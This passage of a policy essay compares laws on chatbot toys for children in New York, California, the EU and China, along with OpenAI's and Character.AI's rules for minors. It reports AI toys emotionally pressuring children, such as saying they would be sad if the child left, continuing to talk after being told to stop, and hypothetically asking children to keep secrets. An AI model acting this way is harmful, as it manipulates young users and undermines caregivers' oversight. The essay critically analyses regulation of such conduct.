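A toy maker might avoid New York's ban by removing the toy's memory. The ban covers only toys that contain an "AI companion", which, according to The Business Council's summary, is a system designed to simulate a lasting relationship by remembering past interactions, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a personal dialogue. In PIRG's test, Miko 3 retained almost nothing between prompts, yet it still said it would be sad if the user left. A toy like that could fall outside the ban and still pressure a child. New York's speech law would apply to it, because that law covers any chatbot that responds adaptively. The speech law also matters for toys that families already own, since neither ban takes those away.

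Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote California's ban, argues in *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk* that parents rely on safety laws when they buy toys, and that a pause will give lawmakers time to write suitable laws. The American Academy of Pediatrics in California, a doctors' group, told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that children shouldn't be a testing ground for unregulated companions. Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored New York's ban, objected to such toys altogether, saying that as the father of three small children he thought there was "no way in hell" a teddy bear should contain a chatbot (City & State, 2026).

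The product tests partly support the bans. Kumma's maker fixed much of the problem after PIRG's first test, but Alilo's bunny failed again a year later. Evidently, not all companies will correct their toys voluntarily. But Kumma's improvement suggests that some faults could be fixed without a pause of four or five years. A state could require toys to pass independent tests before going on sale, as it does for other hazards.

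Sameer Hinduja argues that California's ban won't make children safer. He also doubts that an afternoon in a laboratory can show the effects of a year of play. A ban makes long-term effects harder to study, because fewer families will have the toys. But the lack of evidence is also a reason for caution, since nobody knows how the toys would affect children in the meantime. A trial with a few hundred willing families would teach researchers more than open sales would, and expose far fewer children.

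New York's ban leaves little room for such a trial because it covers distributing chatbot toys as well as selling them, with no exception for research. An earlier draft, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Chatbot Toys*, included a study by several state agencies, but the amended text doesn't. The section that SB 867 adds to California's law contains only the ban and its end date. Lawmakers could therefore face the same question in 2031 with little more evidence than they have now.

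Other opponents worry about liability. The Civil Justice Association of California said the definition of a toy was too vague and would invite lawsuits. The California Retailers Association wanted shops to be liable only if they knew a toy was illegal. That would protect shops misled by importers, but it would also give shops a reason not to check what they sell.

A ban is easier to justify for toys aimed at 3-year-olds than for those aimed at 15-year-olds. A 3-year-old may not be able to tell the toy from a living friend, and she probably has no other chatbot of her own. A 15-year-old who can't buy a robot with a chatbot can open a similar chatbot on a phone. For older children, rules that apply to every companion, whether it is a robot or an app, are likely to matter more than a toy ban.

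These two bans are the main ones so far. Pluribus News' *New York passes 5-year ban on AI toys* reports that a member of Congress had introduced a federal bill on AI toys and that a Maryland bill to regulate them had failed.

### Older laws, Europe and China

Regulators can also use laws that predate AI toys. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive practices, and when a company targets children, the agency considers how an ordinary child would understand the message. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including Character.AI's developer, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they assess companion chatbots' effects on young people, but it didn't accuse them of wrongdoing. Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's developer €5 million in 2025, partly because the app had lacked adequate age checks. Cases like this concern data and age checks, so they don't establish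 what a companion may say.

Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, if this seriously distorts their behaviour and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban covers a system's effects as well as its purpose, so a company can break it without meaning to exploit anyone. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines include the example of a toy that offers children rewards and praise for increasingly dangerous challenges, such as climbing on furniture.

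"I'll be sad all night if you go" is a harder case. It exploits a young child's trust, but one late bedtime probably isn't significant harm. Months of lost sleep or growing isolation might be, though a regulator would have to link them to what the toy said. Since August 2026, the Act has also required companies to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. It may be obvious to an adult but not to a 3-year-old that a plush rabbit isn't alive, so notices written for parents would not inform the child who needs them.

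China has rules specifically for AI services that imitate human personalities and interact emotionally with users. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published a draft in December 2025. The final rules have applied since 15 July 2026 and bar companies from offering minors virtual partners or relatives. The draft required emotional companions to let users leave easily, to stop when asked, and to give a reminder after two hours of continuous use. A rule on leaving addresses the bedtime problem more directly than a notice does. It also covers the failure that annoyed Elias, whose toy kept talking when he told it to "go to bed". But the rules apply to services for the public in mainland China, so they don't necessarily protect a child elsewhere who has a Chinese-made toy.

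### What OpenAI and Character.AI allow

In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Under these principles, the models should put teenagers' safety ahead of other goals, encourage support from people offline, treat teenagers neither as small children nor as adults, and be transparent about what the models can do. The models should also avoid romantic role-play with teenagers and should not help them hide unsafe behaviour from their caregivers.

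These principles leave more to the model's judgment than New York's list does. A friendly opinion about a teenager's short story would fit the principles but might break New York's law. The principles also depend on OpenAI identifying which users are teenagers and on its models following the principles. Common Sense Media's test of ChatGPT's mode for under-18s gives reason to doubt that the models do.

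OpenAI doesn't allow children under 13 to use ChatGPT, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection asked how companies could then sell toys that rely on its models to 3-year-olds. Part of the answer is that OpenAI's customer is the toy company, not the child. OpenAI's usage policies require such customers to protect minors, and its business terms have barred them from sending it personal information about children under 13. A talking toy can hardly avoid hearing such information, since a 5-year-old may volunteer her name, her school and her father's job. Mattel, which announced a partnership with OpenAI in 2025, said its first product would be for older users.

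In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 within a month, rather than rely on improving its characters' replies. Until then, it limited these users to two hours of chat a day and planned to lower the limit gradually. It also introduced new age checks and offered minors guided stories with set choices instead. Without open-ended chat, a character can't beg a teenager to stay. But a 15-year-old who passes for an adult still gets the adult version, without these protections.

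A company can usually change its own rules at any time, and parents can't easily enforce them. But regulators can act against a company that breaks a rule it has published. If a toy maker advertises that its toy rabbit never asks children to keep secrets, and the rabbit does ask them to, a state can sue over the advertisement, even where no law regulates what the rabbit says.
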